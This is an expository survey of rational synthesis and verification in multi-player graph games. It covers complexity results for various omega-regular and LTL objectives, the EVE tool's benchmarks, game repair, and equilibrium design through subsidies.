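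The shortened game stops as soon as a position repeats. None of the three sets can change within a loop, because the changes are irreversible. Eve therefore wins the shortened game if the repeated position meets the condition, and the same player wins the shortened game and the original one, by a general theorem about parity games. The three sets change at most 3k + 1 times in total, so some position repeats within (3k + 2) · n rounds. An algorithm can search the tree of shortened plays depth-first. The tree has exponentially many branches, but the algorithm stores only the current one, which has polynomial length.

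Büchi and co-Büchi objectives require tracking different information. For Büchi objectives, a counter goes through the agents in W in turn, advancing when the current agent visits its target set. The plays stay polynomial in length.

For parity, Streett, Rabin and Muller objectives, Condurache and colleagues add a *last appearance record*, which lists all the vertices in order of their latest visits, with the most recent at the end. Each time the play visits a vertex, that vertex moves to the end of the list, and its previous position is recorded. The vertices visited only finitely often eventually stay at the front. The earliest position recorded infinitely often is therefore the start of the block of vertices visited infinitely often, and this block determines who wins.

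This turns Eve's objective into a parity condition with about 2n colours. The list can change forever, so a play may pass through exponentially many positions before one repeats, and the depth-first search would need exponential space. But parity games can be solved in time polynomial in the number of positions and exponential only in the number of colours. This game has exponentially many positions and polynomially many colours, so solving it takes exponential time and the problem is in EXPTIME.

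### Why the problem is PSPACE-hard

The matching lower bound comes from quantified Boolean formulas, in which every variable has a "for all" or a "there exists" in front. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. Take

∀x ∃y (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y)

The two clauses together mean that x and y are equal. The formula is true, because y can copy x.

In the corresponding game, agent B picks x by moving to the vertex "x = 0" or "x = 1". The system then picks y in the same way. Each of the four value vertices has its own agent, who can continue or leave for a vertex called *exit*. If nobody leaves, B picks one of the two clauses, and the system picks a literal in that clause. The play then stays forever at a vertex named after the literal.

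At *exit*, everybody wins. At a literal, everybody wins except the system and one agent:

| Play ends at | Agent that loses with the system |
|---|---|
| x | the owner of "x = 1" |
| ¬x | the owner of "x = 0" |
| y | the owner of "y = 1" |
| ¬y | the owner of "y = 0" |

The system wins only at *exit*, so it must ensure that no play ending at a literal is an equilibrium outcome. It can do this by copying B's value and then always picking a true literal. Suppose B chooses x = 1, the system chooses y = 1, and B picks the first clause. The system then picks x, and the owner of "x = 1" loses. But the play passed through that agent's vertex, which is a good deviation point because the agent could have left for *exit* there and won. The same happens for every other choice B can make, so all equilibria lead to *exit*.

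Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃y ∀x (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y), which is false. The system must now pick y first. If it picks y = 1, B answers with x = 0, the two value agents continue, and B picks the first clause, x ∨ ¬y, which is false. If the system then picks x, the owner of "x = 1" loses, but it could not have left because the play never visited its vertex. If the system picks ¬y, the same is true for the owner of "y = 0". All the other agents win, so the play is an equilibrium outcome in which the system loses. B has a similar answer to y = 0, so the problem has no solution.

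For every formula, the system can always pick a true literal if and only if it has a winning strategy for choosing the values of the "there exists" variables, that is, if and only if the formula is true. The result for each player depends only on where the play ends, so the objectives fit all eight classes. For a formula with m variables, the game needs 2m + 1 agents. The cooperative version is trivial, because the designer can suggest that the value agents leave for *exit*.

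### Results by objective

The table compares the non-cooperative results of Condurache and colleagues with the two-player games that ordinary synthesis has to solve.

| Objective | Two-player game | Any number of agents | Fixed number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, reachability, Büchi, co-Büchi | PTIME | PSPACE-complete | PTIME-complete |
| Parity | in NP and coNP | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | in PSPACE, NP-hard and coNP-hard |
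| Streett | coNP-complete | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-complete |
| Rabin | NP-complete | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-complete |
| Muller (as a Boolean formula) | PSPACE-complete | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-complete |

The 2016 paper also lists LTL as 2EXPTIME-complete, which later work confirmed.

For the four simplest objectives, all the difficulty comes from the number of agents. If that number is fixed, the emptiness game has polynomial size, and Eve's objective combines a fixed number of simple conditions. If it isn't fixed, complexity increases most for Büchi objectives, from polynomial time in the cooperative problem to PSPACE-complete. In the cooperative problem, Ummels's algorithm could keep enlarging the set of vertices that the play visits infinitely often, but this doesn't help when the agents pick the play.

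Rabin objectives are harder even with a single agent. The two-player game is NP-complete and the cooperative problem is in P^NP, but the non-cooperative problem is PSPACE-complete. To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose that agent 1 could leave for a vertex where everybody wins, but enters some game G instead. Every play in G that agent 1 loses then has a good deviation point, so the system has to ensure

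φ₀ ∨ ¬φ₁

in G. If both objectives are Rabin, ¬φ₁ is a Streett objective. The system then faces a mixture of the two types, and neither side can rely on memoryless strategies any more.

With parity objectives, the same reasoning gives a disjunction of parity conditions. Condurache and colleagues prove NP-hardness with two agents and coNP-hardness with three, by reductions from two-player games whose objectives are disjunctions or conjunctions of parity conditions. The non-cooperative problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm unless PTIME equals NP, even if ordinary parity games turn out to have one.

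All these problems are decidable, but *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* shows that decidability is lost when the win-or-lose objectives are replaced by automata that compare pairs of plays.

### The remaining gaps

When the number of agents is not fixed, the published lower bound for parity, Streett, Rabin and Muller objectives is PSPACE and the upper bound is EXPTIME. Kupferman and Shenwald describe the complexity for Rabin objectives as "going higher" when the number of players is not fixed, but only the upper bound is known to rise.

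The gap looks closable by solving the emptiness game for one pair (W, D) at a time instead of building one exponential parity game:

1. For the current pair, list the moves that change W or D, and determine recursively who wins from the positions they lead to.
2. Replace each of those positions with a vertex where Eve wins or loses immediately.
3. Solve what is left. It is a game on a graph of polynomial size, and since W and D are now constant, Eve's objective is a Boolean formula over the vertices that the play visits infinitely often. This is an ordinary two-player Muller game, which polynomial space is enough to solve.

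The recursion is at most 2k levels deep, and each level stores a polynomial amount of information. The whole computation therefore fits in polynomial space, which would make all four problems PSPACE-complete.

This argument doesn't help with the other gap, for parity objectives and a fixed number of agents. In 2024, *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* still cited that problem as being in PSPACE and both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

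### Simultaneous moves

Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2018), in *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis for Concurrent Games*, extend the method to games in which all players choose actions at once. They let every player see everyone's past actions, so there is never any doubt about who deviated. But a node of the strategy tree can no longer stand for a sequence of vertices alone, because different actions can lead to the same vertex. They therefore skip the automaton and define a zero-sum game between Eve and Adam directly. The positions again contain W and D, and each round has four moves:

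1. Eve names the system's action, and an action for each agent in W.
2. Adam names an action for every agent.
3. Eve has now seen these actions and can suggest a different one to any agent that is in neither set.
4. Adam decides what the agents actually do. If the other agents act as in move 2, an agent that takes Eve's suggestion joins W, and one that refuses it joins D. An agent in W that departs from the action in move 1 goes to D.

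The winning condition is the same as before. The paper concludes that the non-cooperative problem is in PSPACE for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives and in EXPTIME for Muller objectives. With a fixed number of agents, these bounds drop to PTIME and PSPACE respectively. The lower bounds carry over from turn-based games, the special case where only one player's action matters at each vertex.

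However, the proof has a gap. It adapts the lemma on good deviation points by requiring a single strategy for the deviating agent that wins against everything the other agents might do later. If every losing play has such a deviation, the system's strategy is a solution. But the converse relied on determinacy, which fails when players move simultaneously and can't randomise.

The problem arises in a small game where the system has no choices. Agent 1 first chooses between stopping and going on. If it stops, the play ends at a vertex called *lost*. If it goes on, agents 1 and 2 simultaneously pick channel A or channel B. The play goes to *connected* if they pick the same channel and to *lost* otherwise. The system and agent 1 want to reach *connected*, and agent 2 wins whatever happens.

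Agent 1 wins in every equilibrium, because agent 2's strategy fixes a channel and agent 1 can continue and pick the same one. The system therefore also wins in every equilibrium, and at least one equilibrium exists, so the problem has a solution. But agent 1 has no single strategy that matches both of agent 2's possible choices, so under the 2018 definition the play in which agent 1 stops has no good deviation point. Eve also loses the zero-sum game, because once agent 1 is in W, Eve has to name agent 1's channel before Adam names agent 2's.

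Kupferman and Shenwald later reversed the quantifiers, so that a losing agent must have a winning answer to each profile of the others, possibly a different one for each profile. By determinacy, this is equivalent to having a strategy that wins if the agent sees the others' current actions before choosing its own.

The same repair works for the zero-sum game. In each round, Eve chooses the system's action and gives each agent outside D a table listing what the agent should do for each combination of the others' actions. She can leave entries blank for an agent in neither W nor D. Adam then picks all the agents' actions. An agent in neither set joins W if it follows its table and D if it doesn't, but stays in neither if the entry is blank. An agent in W that departs from its table moves to D.

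The sets still change at most 2k times, and the tables are no larger than the transition table in the input, so the PSPACE and EXPTIME bounds for any number of agents still hold. The PTIME bound for a fixed number of agents needs another argument, because Eve can choose among exponentially many tables. The same problem arises in Kupferman and Shenwald's algorithm for concurrent games with LTL objectives, which avoids it by spreading each table over a sequence of tree nodes.

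The 2017 version of the paper also proposes remedies for system strategies that succeed only because no equilibrium exists. One is to allow only games in which, at every vertex, at most one agent besides the system has a real choice. Fixing the system's strategy then leaves the agents with a turn-based game, which always has an equilibrium. The restriction also restores determinacy, so the 2018 lemma is correct as stated for these games.

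## Checking a given design and changing the agents' incentives (2015 onward)

Synthesis algorithms search for a program. Often a designer already has one and only needs to know whether it will work with self-interested agents. This problem is called rational verification. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, distinguish two versions of it, for a property φ written in LTL:

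- **E-Nash:** does some Nash equilibrium of the agents have an outcome that satisfies φ?
- **A-Nash:** does every Nash equilibrium have an outcome that satisfies φ?

Their games have no separate player 0, and a finished program is a fixed part of the game. If φ is the system's objective φ₀, the two versions are the cooperative and the non-cooperative problem without the quantifier ∃y₀. An algorithm for one version also solves the other, because every equilibrium satisfies φ exactly when no equilibrium satisfies ¬φ. The answer to A-Nash is therefore "yes" if there are no equilibria, which is the same loophole as in non-cooperative synthesis.

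Ordinary verification, or model checking, determines whether φ holds on every run the program allows. On the three-vertex graph of the previous sections, the program that moves from 2 to 3 fails this check when φ is the property that the play reaches 2, because the agent could stay at 1 forever. The program passes rational verification because the agent wants to reach 3 and can do so only through 2.

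### Why checking is easier than finding

Non-cooperative synthesis was difficult because the agents' winning regions depend on a program that the algorithm has not found yet. In verification the program is known, so an algorithm can combine it with the game graph into a larger graph whose vertices also record the program's memory, and on which only the agents have choices. The algorithm computes each agent's winning region once, then looks for a path that violates φ₀ and never enters the winning region of any agent that loses on that path. The program fails exactly when such a path exists.

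On the three-vertex graph, for example, the path 1, 1, 1, … shows that the program that stays at 2 forever fails.

| Objectives | Check that a program works in every equilibrium | Find such a program |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Parity | coNP-complete | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) proves the parity result. The certificate for a "no" answer consists of a lasso on which the system loses and, for each vertex of a losing agent, evidence that the other agents can keep that agent from winning.

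With LTL objectives and at least two agents, checking a design is as hard as finding one, because computing one agent's winning region already requires solving a two-player LTL game. A single agent has no opponents once the program is fixed, so deciding whether it can win means searching for one path, which takes only polynomial space.

The design may also be unfinished. In *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024) take a machine that allows several moves in some situations, and so represents many possible programs, and ask whether all of these programs work in every equilibrium. For reachability objectives, this problem is still coNP-complete. A counterexample is again one path, but the system's open choices can now help to punish an agent that leaves that path. The paper also studies agents who cooperate towards Pareto-optimal outcomes. Other work verifies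 agents whose preferences are given by automata.

### EVE and its measurements

Gutierrez and colleagues implemented both versions in a tool called EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment. The user describes each agent as a module in the Simple Reactive Modules Language. A module controls some Boolean variables and has a list of guarded commands, each with a condition and an assignment. If several conditions hold at once, the agent chooses which command to execute. The user also gives each agent an LTL goal, and EVE then works as follows:

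1. It translates every goal into a deterministic parity automaton and combines these automata with the graph that the modules describe. The result is a concurrent game with parity objectives.
2. For each agent, it solves a parity game to find where the other agents can keep that agent from winning.
3. It goes through all possible sets W of winners. For each W, it restricts the graph to the part where the others can punish every agent outside W, and looks there for a path on which everyone in W wins.
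4. For E-Nash, the path must also satisfy φ. For A-Nash, EVE looks for a path that satisfies ¬φ.

The running time is doubly exponential in the length of the goals and exponential in the number of agents.

One case study is a gossip protocol, in which servers that hold copies of the same data alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates (gossiping). Each server's goal is to gossip infinitely often. Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with two older tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, on a desktop PC with 8 GB of memory and a limit of two hours per run. The table gives the time in seconds to decide whether an equilibrium exists.

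| Servers | States | Edges | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 760.65 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 2.30 | 10.06 | over 7,200 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 16.63 | 255.02 | over 7,200 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203.05 | 5,156.48 | over 7,200 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697.49 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

EVE scales best, but it takes 78 minutes with only eight servers. With six servers, it needed 634 seconds for E-Nash and 336 seconds for A-Nash, and with seven it timed out on both.

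EVE's lead is even larger for E-Nash and A-Nash, but that comparison is less fair. PRALINE and MCMAS can only look for *some* equilibrium, so Gutierrez and colleagues had to add two agents to the game. One controls a new signal p and wants φ ∨ (p ↔ q), and the other controls q and wants φ ∨ ¬(p ↔ q). Both win if φ holds; otherwise they are in the matching game, which has no equilibrium. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one that satisfies φ. EVE checks φ directly, without the extra agents.

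The case studies measure speed and give little evidence on whether assuming rational agents is useful. In the gossip protocol, EVE confirmed that no equilibrium has all servers gossiping forever. But two servers that gossip at the same time must both return to serving at the next step, so no run has this property, and model checking would have been enough to show this.

The other case study is a voting protocol for access to a shared data item. Processes 1 to n request access in turn, and the others vote on each request. If a request fails, the turn passes to the next process, and process n always gets access if its turn comes. Each process wants access infinitely often. Gutierrez and colleagues state that every process achieves this in every equilibrium. Under the rules they describe, however, everyone always voting "no" is an equilibrium. Only process n then gets access, and the others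 cannot change this because they have no vote on their own requests. With eight processes, EVE took 167 seconds to decide whether an equilibrium exists, 486 seconds for E-Nash and 747 seconds for A-Nash.

A third experiment places two robots on a grid with random obstacles. The average time to find an equilibrium rose from 0.4 seconds on a 3 × 3 grid to 51 seconds on an 8 × 8 grid. Gutierrez and colleagues found that most of the time goes into building the parity game rather than solving it.

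### Tools that disagree

Different tools can give different answers for the same game, because they differ in what a strategy can observe. Almagor, Avni and Kupferman (2015), in *Repairing Multi-Player Games*, illustrate this with a three-agent game. Agents 1 and 2 simultaneously choose 0 or 1. If both choose 0, the play goes to c; otherwise, agent 3 sends it to a or b. Agent 1 wants a, agent 2 wants b and agent 3 wants c.

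The play to c is an equilibrium outcome if agent 3 can see the others' choices, because agent 3 can threaten to go to b if agent 1 deviates and to a if agent 2 does. If agent 3 sees only that the play didn't reach c, it has to respond the same way to either deviation, so one of the other two agents gains by deviating.

EVE's strategies can depend on past actions, while those of PRALINE and MCMAS depend only on the states visited. Gutierrez and colleagues ran all three tools on a family of three-agent games where this difference matters. EVE found an equilibrium in every game, and PRALINE found none. MCMAS also found none in the smaller games, and it began to exceed the time limit at 17 states. MCMAS considers only memoryless strategies, so in another family of games it missed an equilibrium that the other two tools found. A user therefore has to know what the real agents can observe and remember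 before relying on any of these answers.

### No tool for the non-cooperative problem

EVE can also construct strategies, but only for all the agents together, which is the cooperative problem. For the non-cooperative problem, EVE does not search for a program, but a designer can test a candidate program by writing it as a module without choices, checking that an equilibrium exists, and running A-Nash.

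No published tool appears to perform non-cooperative rational synthesis, even for small games. *On Reconfigurable Bisimulation, with an Application to the Distributed Synthesis Problem* (2025) presents SynTM, a tool that synthesises a single machine and then distributes it over several components that work together and have no goals of their own. Suitable benchmarks are also lacking, according to the paper's evaluation, because existing collections are for single-agent synthesis and are hard to adapt.

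### Repairing a game

Sometimes no program works, or the agents have no equilibrium at all. The designer may then be able to change the game. Almagor and colleagues study the cheapest way to do this, and begin with two users who each want a file. Each can request it from the other user (u) or from a slower repository (r):

- If only one user chooses u, that user succeeds and the other does not.
- If both choose r, neither succeeds.
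- If both choose u, they compete for a connection that works in only one direction at a time. Each picks a bit, and whether the bits match decides who succeeds.

This game has no equilibrium, because a user who fails could always have succeeded by choosing u and, if necessary, the right bit. Suppose the designer can change, at a cost of 1, whether a vertex counts as a success for a user. One such change is enough to create an equilibrium. If user 2 accepts slow delivery when user 1 chooses u and user 2 chooses r, both users succeed and neither has a reason to deviate. Accepting slow delivery when both choose r would also work but requires two changes.

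In general, the input gives a budget and a price for including each vertex in each agent's target set or leaving it out. The problem is to decide whether some choice of target sets within the budget gives the game a Nash equilibrium. A second version also requires the set of winners to be valuable enough to the designer. If only one player's success has value, this version is cooperative rational synthesis in a game that the designer can repair. Almagor and colleagues chose the cooperative setting because agents who accept a repair for a price are probably also willing to follow a suggestion.

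The repair problem is NP-complete for reachability, co-Büchi and parity objectives, where deciding whether an equilibrium exists is already NP-complete. For Büchi objectives, an algorithm can decide existence in polynomial time, but repair is NP-complete if each change costs 1. The proof uses the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain all of a list of elements:

1. There is one agent per element and one per set. The play goes through the elements in order, and each element's agent picks a set that contains it.
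2. The play then enters a vertex that belongs to the chosen set. There, the set's agent and each element's agent can decide alone whether the play stays or moves on, given what the others do.
3. The set's agent wins if the play stays forever. The elements' agents win only if it reaches the end.

Neither result is stable unless the designer makes the end a success for the set's agent as well, at a cost of 1. The designer must do this once for each set that the play uses, so the minimum-cost repair corresponds to the smallest cover.

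With a fixed number of agents and a cost of 1 per change, repair takes polynomial time for Büchi and reachability objectives but remains NP-complete for co-Büchi and parity. The complexity also depends on which changes are allowed. For Büchi objectives with two agents, the problem is NP-complete if the designer can only remove targets, but solvable in polynomial time if the designer can only add them.

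Almagor and colleagues also let the designer redirect edges or take control of some agents for a price. Controlling an agent has the same effect on stability as making every vertex a target for that agent, since an agent that always wins has no reason to deviate.

### Creating an equilibrium with a subsidy

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019), in *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, leave the agents' goals alone and pay them instead. Every state s gives agent i an integer reward wᵢ(s), and the agent wants to maximise its *mean payoff*, the long-run average of its rewards. The designer adds a subsidy κᵢ(s), which is a non-negative integer, and the sum of all the subsidies must not exceed a budget β. There are again two versions:

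- **Weak implementation:** after the subsidies, some Nash equilibrium satisfies the designer's formula φ.
- **Strong implementation:** after the subsidies, at least one Nash equilibrium exists and all of them satisfy φ.

For example, suppose a machine earns 1 for each step serving clients and 0 for each step installing an update. After each update, it must serve for at least one step. The designer wants infinitely many updates, G F *update*. If the machine repeatedly serves for k steps and then updates, with a subsidy of c per update, it earns an average of (k + c)/(k + 1) per step. If it only serves, it earns an average of 1.

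| Subsidy c | Average with regular updates | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | k/(k + 1), always below 1 | the machine eventually stops updating |
| 1 | exactly 1 | the machine may update forever or stop |
| 2 | (k + 2)/(k + 1), at most 3/2 | the machine updates forever |

A budget of 1 is therefore enough for weak implementation, and strong implementation needs 2. The first row relies on Gutierrez and colleagues' assumption that strategies have finite memory. With unlimited memory, the machine could update at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on and still average 1.

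Each subsidy counts only once toward the budget, although the machine receives it at every update. The budget therefore limits the rates the designer can offer, not the total paid.

*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, the journal version by Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2023), gives an example in which two robots on a small grid each travel back and forth between two corners. A robot loses 1 for every move and earns 3 for each arrival. Both robots can go through either of two middle squares, and each averages 1/2 whichever it uses. In some equilibria they keep colliding in a middle square. If the designer adds 1 to a robot's reward for arriving at either corner through one of the squares, the robot can average 1, but only by eventually using that square on every trip. Rewarding each robot for using a different square eliminates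 all the equilibria with endless collisions. Weak implementation would have needed no added rewards here, because the robots already had collision-free equilibria.

### How hard is it to find the subsidies?

The algorithm guesses a subsidy scheme and, for each agent i, a value zᵢ such that the other agents can keep i's average payoff at or below zᵢ if i deviates. It removes the moves from which an agent i could deviate and get more than zᵢ, then looks for a path that satisfies φ and gives every agent i an average payoff of at least zᵢ.

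If φ is an LTL formula, both weak and strong implementation are PSPACE-complete. They are much harder, needing doubly exponential time, when the agents themselves have LTL goals. The complexity is lower here because only the designer's formula is in LTL, and it is used only in the path search. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) shows that E-Nash for the agents considered here is also PSPACE-complete, so choosing the subsidies doesn't raise the complexity class.

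For formulas of the form (G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₖ), weak implementation is NP-complete. The path search becomes a linear program whose variables count how often a cycle uses each edge. The constraints require the cycle to enter each vertex as often as it leaves, give every agent a high enough average and visit the right states. Strong implementation is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in nondeterministic polynomial time with an NP oracle. The extra difficulty comes from needing subsidies that work for *all* equilibria.

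A subsidy attached to a state does not depend on how the play reached that state. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023) therefore also considers taxes that depend on the history of play, and *Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that such dynamic schemes can achieve more than static ones.

For example, suppose the designer wants the updating machine to settle into updating at every third step in every equilibrium. With a fixed subsidy, the machine does best by updating as often as possible or never, or else every update rate gives it the same payoff. But if the designer pays 3 only for updates that follow exactly two serving steps, the machine does best by updating at every third step, for an average payoff of 5/3. A dynamic scheme is a program that reacts to the agents and outputs payments, which brings incentive design close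 to rational synthesis.

### Comparison with mechanism design

Gutierrez and colleagues place equilibrium design between mechanism design and rational verification. The main differences are:

| | Mechanism design | Rational synthesis | Equilibrium design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer chooses | the rules of the game | one player's strategy | subsidies within a budget |
| The agents' goals are | often private | part of the input | part of the input |
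| The designer cares about | the agents' final payoffs | a property of an endless run | a property of an endless run |

Mechanism designers usually also care about the agents' welfare. In the 2019 version of equilibrium design, the designer may pay some agents and ignore others if that satisfies φ. The journal version lets the designer set a minimum for the agents' total payoff or for the worst-off agent's payoff. Adding either requirement doesn't change the complexity classes for weak and strong implementation.

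The assumption that the designer knows the agents' goals is harder to remove. *Achieving an Efficient and Fair Equilibrium Through Taxation* (2017) notes that mechanism design, for example in auctions, often concentrates on getting players to reveal private information credibly. Equilibrium design assumes that the designer knows the whole game. If the updating machine earned 3 for each serving step, a subsidy of 2 would be too small and it would stop updating. Asking the machine what it earns doesn't solve the problem, because a machine that earns 1 could report 3. The designer would then offer 4 per update instead of 2, which would raise the machine's best average from 3/2 to 5/2. Mechanism design looks for payment rules that make honest reports the best choice, a property called incentive compatibility. Gutierrez and colleagues explicitly do not require this property of their subsidies.

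## The complexity of temporal-logic goals settled (2018–2024)

Non-cooperative synthesis with LTL objectives is 2EXPTIME-complete, but the first published proof of that bound contained a mistake, which was discovered in 2018. A correct proof for games with several agents followed in 2022, and it also shows how much each part of the input contributes to the complexity.

### The missing alternation

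In 2016, Kupferman and colleagues concluded that non-cooperative synthesis is no more complex than ordinary synthesis. They counted one alternation in the Strategy Logic formula that expresses the problem. Checking a formula with d alternations takes at most (d + 1)-fold exponential time, so they placed the problem in 2EXPTIME.

But the equilibrium condition stands to the left of an implication, which turns its ∀ into ∃. Let z = (z₁, …, zₙ) contain an alternative strategy for each agent, and let NoGain(y, z) express that no agent i gains by switching from yᵢ to zᵢ. For Nash equilibrium, the formula is then

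∃y₀ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ ∃z ( ¬NoGain(y, z) ∨ φ₀(y) )

It has two alternations, so the rule gives only 3EXPTIME.

The extra exponential comes from the translation into tree automata, where m is the total length of the objectives:

1. A nondeterministic automaton with 2^O(m) states can check the part in brackets and pick z as it goes down the tree.
2. To handle ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ, the construction complements this automaton, which makes it alternating. It then has to make the result nondeterministic before it can remove y₁, …, yₙ from the labels. This produces 2^(2^O(m)) states.
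3. Complementing again gives another alternating automaton, and ∃y₀ requires a second conversion, to 2^(2^(2^O(m))) states.

The cooperative formula needs only one such conversion.

Almagor and colleagues corrected the bound in a footnote in 2018. Two of the three, Orna Kupferman and Giuseppe Perelli, had also written the 2016 paper. All three thank Bastien Maubert for finding an error in the same analysis in an earlier version of their 2018 paper.

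The correction left a gap between the lower bound, 2EXPTIME, and the best proven upper bound, 3EXPTIME, so it remained open whether the problem was harder than ordinary synthesis.

### Closing the gap for one agent

Kupferman and Shenwald (2021), in *Perspective Multi-Player Games*, closed the gap for turn-based games with a single agent. They were mainly interested in players who see only the vertices they own, but their argument also covers players who see everything. It distinguishes two cases for a program π₀:

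- **Some play that π₀ allows satisfies φ₁.** The agent can then win, so a play on which it loses is never an equilibrium outcome. The program is a solution if and only if every play it allows satisfies φ₀ ∨ ¬φ₁.
- **No play that π₀ allows satisfies φ₁.** The agent loses whatever it does, so every play is an equilibrium outcome. The program is a solution if and only if every play it allows satisfies φ₀.

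Both cases are now combinations of conditions of the form "some branch of the strategy tree satisfies ψ" and "every branch satisfies ψ", with no reference to equilibria. An algorithm can check these combinations in doubly exponential time.

With several agents, this division is too coarse, because whether one agent can win depends on what the others do and may change from one history to the next. An algorithm must therefore determine where each agent could have started to win.

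### Certified strategy trees

Kupferman and Shenwald put this information into the tree itself. The algorithm in their 2022 paper looks for a program together with a certificate that the program works. The certificate is based on good deviation points, the histories from which a losing agent could have secured a win. Condurache and colleagues showed that, in a solution, every play that the system loses has a good deviation point.

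Each node of a certified strategy tree stands for a history and has a label with two parts:

- **A move or a blank.** At a system vertex, this is the program's next move. At a vertex of agent i, a blank means that the certificate says nothing about i here, and a move belongs to a strategy with which i can win from this point on.
- **The name of a player.** This gives the reason why the branch is acceptable. The system's name means that the system wins, and agent i's name means that i loses but passed a good deviation point.

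The three-vertex graph from the earlier sections has a simple certificate. The agent decides whether to move from 1 to 2 and wants to reach 3. The system wants to reach 2, and the program always moves from 2 to 3.

| History | Move | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | agent |
| 1, 1 and longer stays at 1 | blank | agent |
| any history that has reached 2 | 3 | system |

On the branch 1, 1, 1, … the name is always "agent". The agent loses there, although it could have won by moving to 2 at the start. On every other branch, the name eventually becomes "system", and the system wins.

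The program that stays at 2 forever has no certificate. The system loses on 1, 1, 1, …, so the label would have to name the agent, but the agent has no winning strategy to write down.

An automaton has to check the following conditions on the branches that the program allows:

1. Where an agent's node contains a move, the moves written for that agent from there on win against everything the other agents might do.
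2. On every branch, the name eventually stops changing.
3. If the final name is an agent's, the branch passes a node where that agent's winning strategy begins.
4. If the final name is an agent's, that agent loses on the branch.
5. If the final name is the system's, the system wins on the branch.

Every condition has the form "on all branches, …", and the tree already contains the information that an automaton would otherwise have to guess, so a *universal* automaton is enough. It sends copies of itself down the tree without making nondeterministic choices, and accepts if all the copies accept. Its size is polynomial in the graph and exponential in the objectives. Converting it to a nondeterministic automaton to test emptiness adds one more exponential, which gives 2EXPTIME.

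The certificate avoids the third exponential because it moves the last ∃ to the front. In the formula, an agent may choose its deviation zᵢ after seeing the others' complete strategies, including their future moves, whereas in the tree the deviation can depend only on the history so far. This restriction makes no difference in a turn-based game. Such games are determined, so an agent that has an answer to every combination of the others' strategies also has a single strategy that beats them all.

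### Why a larger graph costs little

A nondeterministic automaton that replaces a universal one has to record which copies of the universal automaton are present at a node. Each copy's state contains a vertex of the graph and a state of the automaton for some objective. With 1,000 vertices and 10 objective-automaton states, there are 10,000 pairs and therefore 2^10,000 sets of pairs.

But a node of the tree is a history, so all the copies at that node have the same current vertex. The new automaton therefore stores one vertex and a set of objective states, which gives only 1,000 × 2^10 = 1,024,000 combinations. (The actual construction stores somewhat more than a set, but the same saving applies.) Doubling the number of vertices doubles this number instead of squaring the original one. The number of combinations is exponential only in the number of objective states, which is already exponential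 in the length of the formulas.

### What each objective costs

The table shows how the running time grows with each part of the input when the number of agents is fixed, according to Kupferman and Shenwald.

| Problem | Game graph | System's objective | Agents' objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synthesis | polynomial | doubly exponential | none |
| Cooperative | polynomial | exponential | doubly exponential |
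| Non-cooperative | polynomial | doubly exponential | doubly exponential |

The cooperative problem is thus easier than ordinary synthesis in terms of the system's specification, because φ₀ has to hold on only one branch, the outcome of the suggested profile. A nondeterministic automaton of exponential size can follow that branch and guess how it continues.

In ordinary synthesis, φ₀ has to hold on every branch of the strategy tree, so an automaton can't check it by guessing the future. Suppose the automaton guesses at the first step whether a client will ever cancel. One of the guesses is right on a single run, but the tree can contain branches where the client cancels and branches where it never does. These branches start at the same root, so neither guess is right for all of them. The algorithm therefore has to track φ₀ without guessing, which adds the second exponential.

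The agents' objectives do not benefit in the same way, because an agent i that loses in the outcome must also lose on every branch it could reach by deviating, so the algorithm has to check ¬φᵢ on many branches. Winning agents need no such check. The algorithm goes through the possible sets of winners one at a time, and if every agent wins, it only needs to find a path that satisfies all the objectives. Kupferman and Shenwald suggest trying this case first in the one-agent game, as a courtesy to the agent and because it takes only exponential time.

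### Lower bounds from two copies of a game

To prove that the agents' objectives really cost two exponentials, Kupferman and Shenwald start from an ordinary synthesis problem, a two-player game G in which the system must achieve an LTL formula ψ. This problem is 2EXPTIME-hard even if G has a fixed size. They build a new game from two copies of G and a new starting vertex, where the agent chooses which copy to enter:

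- The system wins if the play is in copy 1.
- The agent wins if the play is in copy 2 and violates ψ.

The system's objective is now a short formula of fixed length, and ψ appears only in the agent's objective.

Suppose the system has a strategy that guarantees ψ in G. It follows this strategy in whichever copy the agent enters, and the designer suggests that the agent enter copy 1. The agent loses there, but it would also lose in copy 2, so the profile is an equilibrium and the system wins. If the system has no such strategy, then whatever program the designer picks, the agent can enter copy 2 and violate ψ, so it never stays in copy 1. The cooperative problem therefore has a solution if and only if the system can guarantee ψ.

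For the non-cooperative problem, the agent's own goal must give it a reason to choose copy 1. Kupferman and Shenwald let the agent win in copy 1 if ψ holds and in copy 2 if ψ fails. If a program guarantees ψ, the agent can win only in copy 1. Against any other program, the agent can win in copy 2, which gives an equilibrium in which the system loses.

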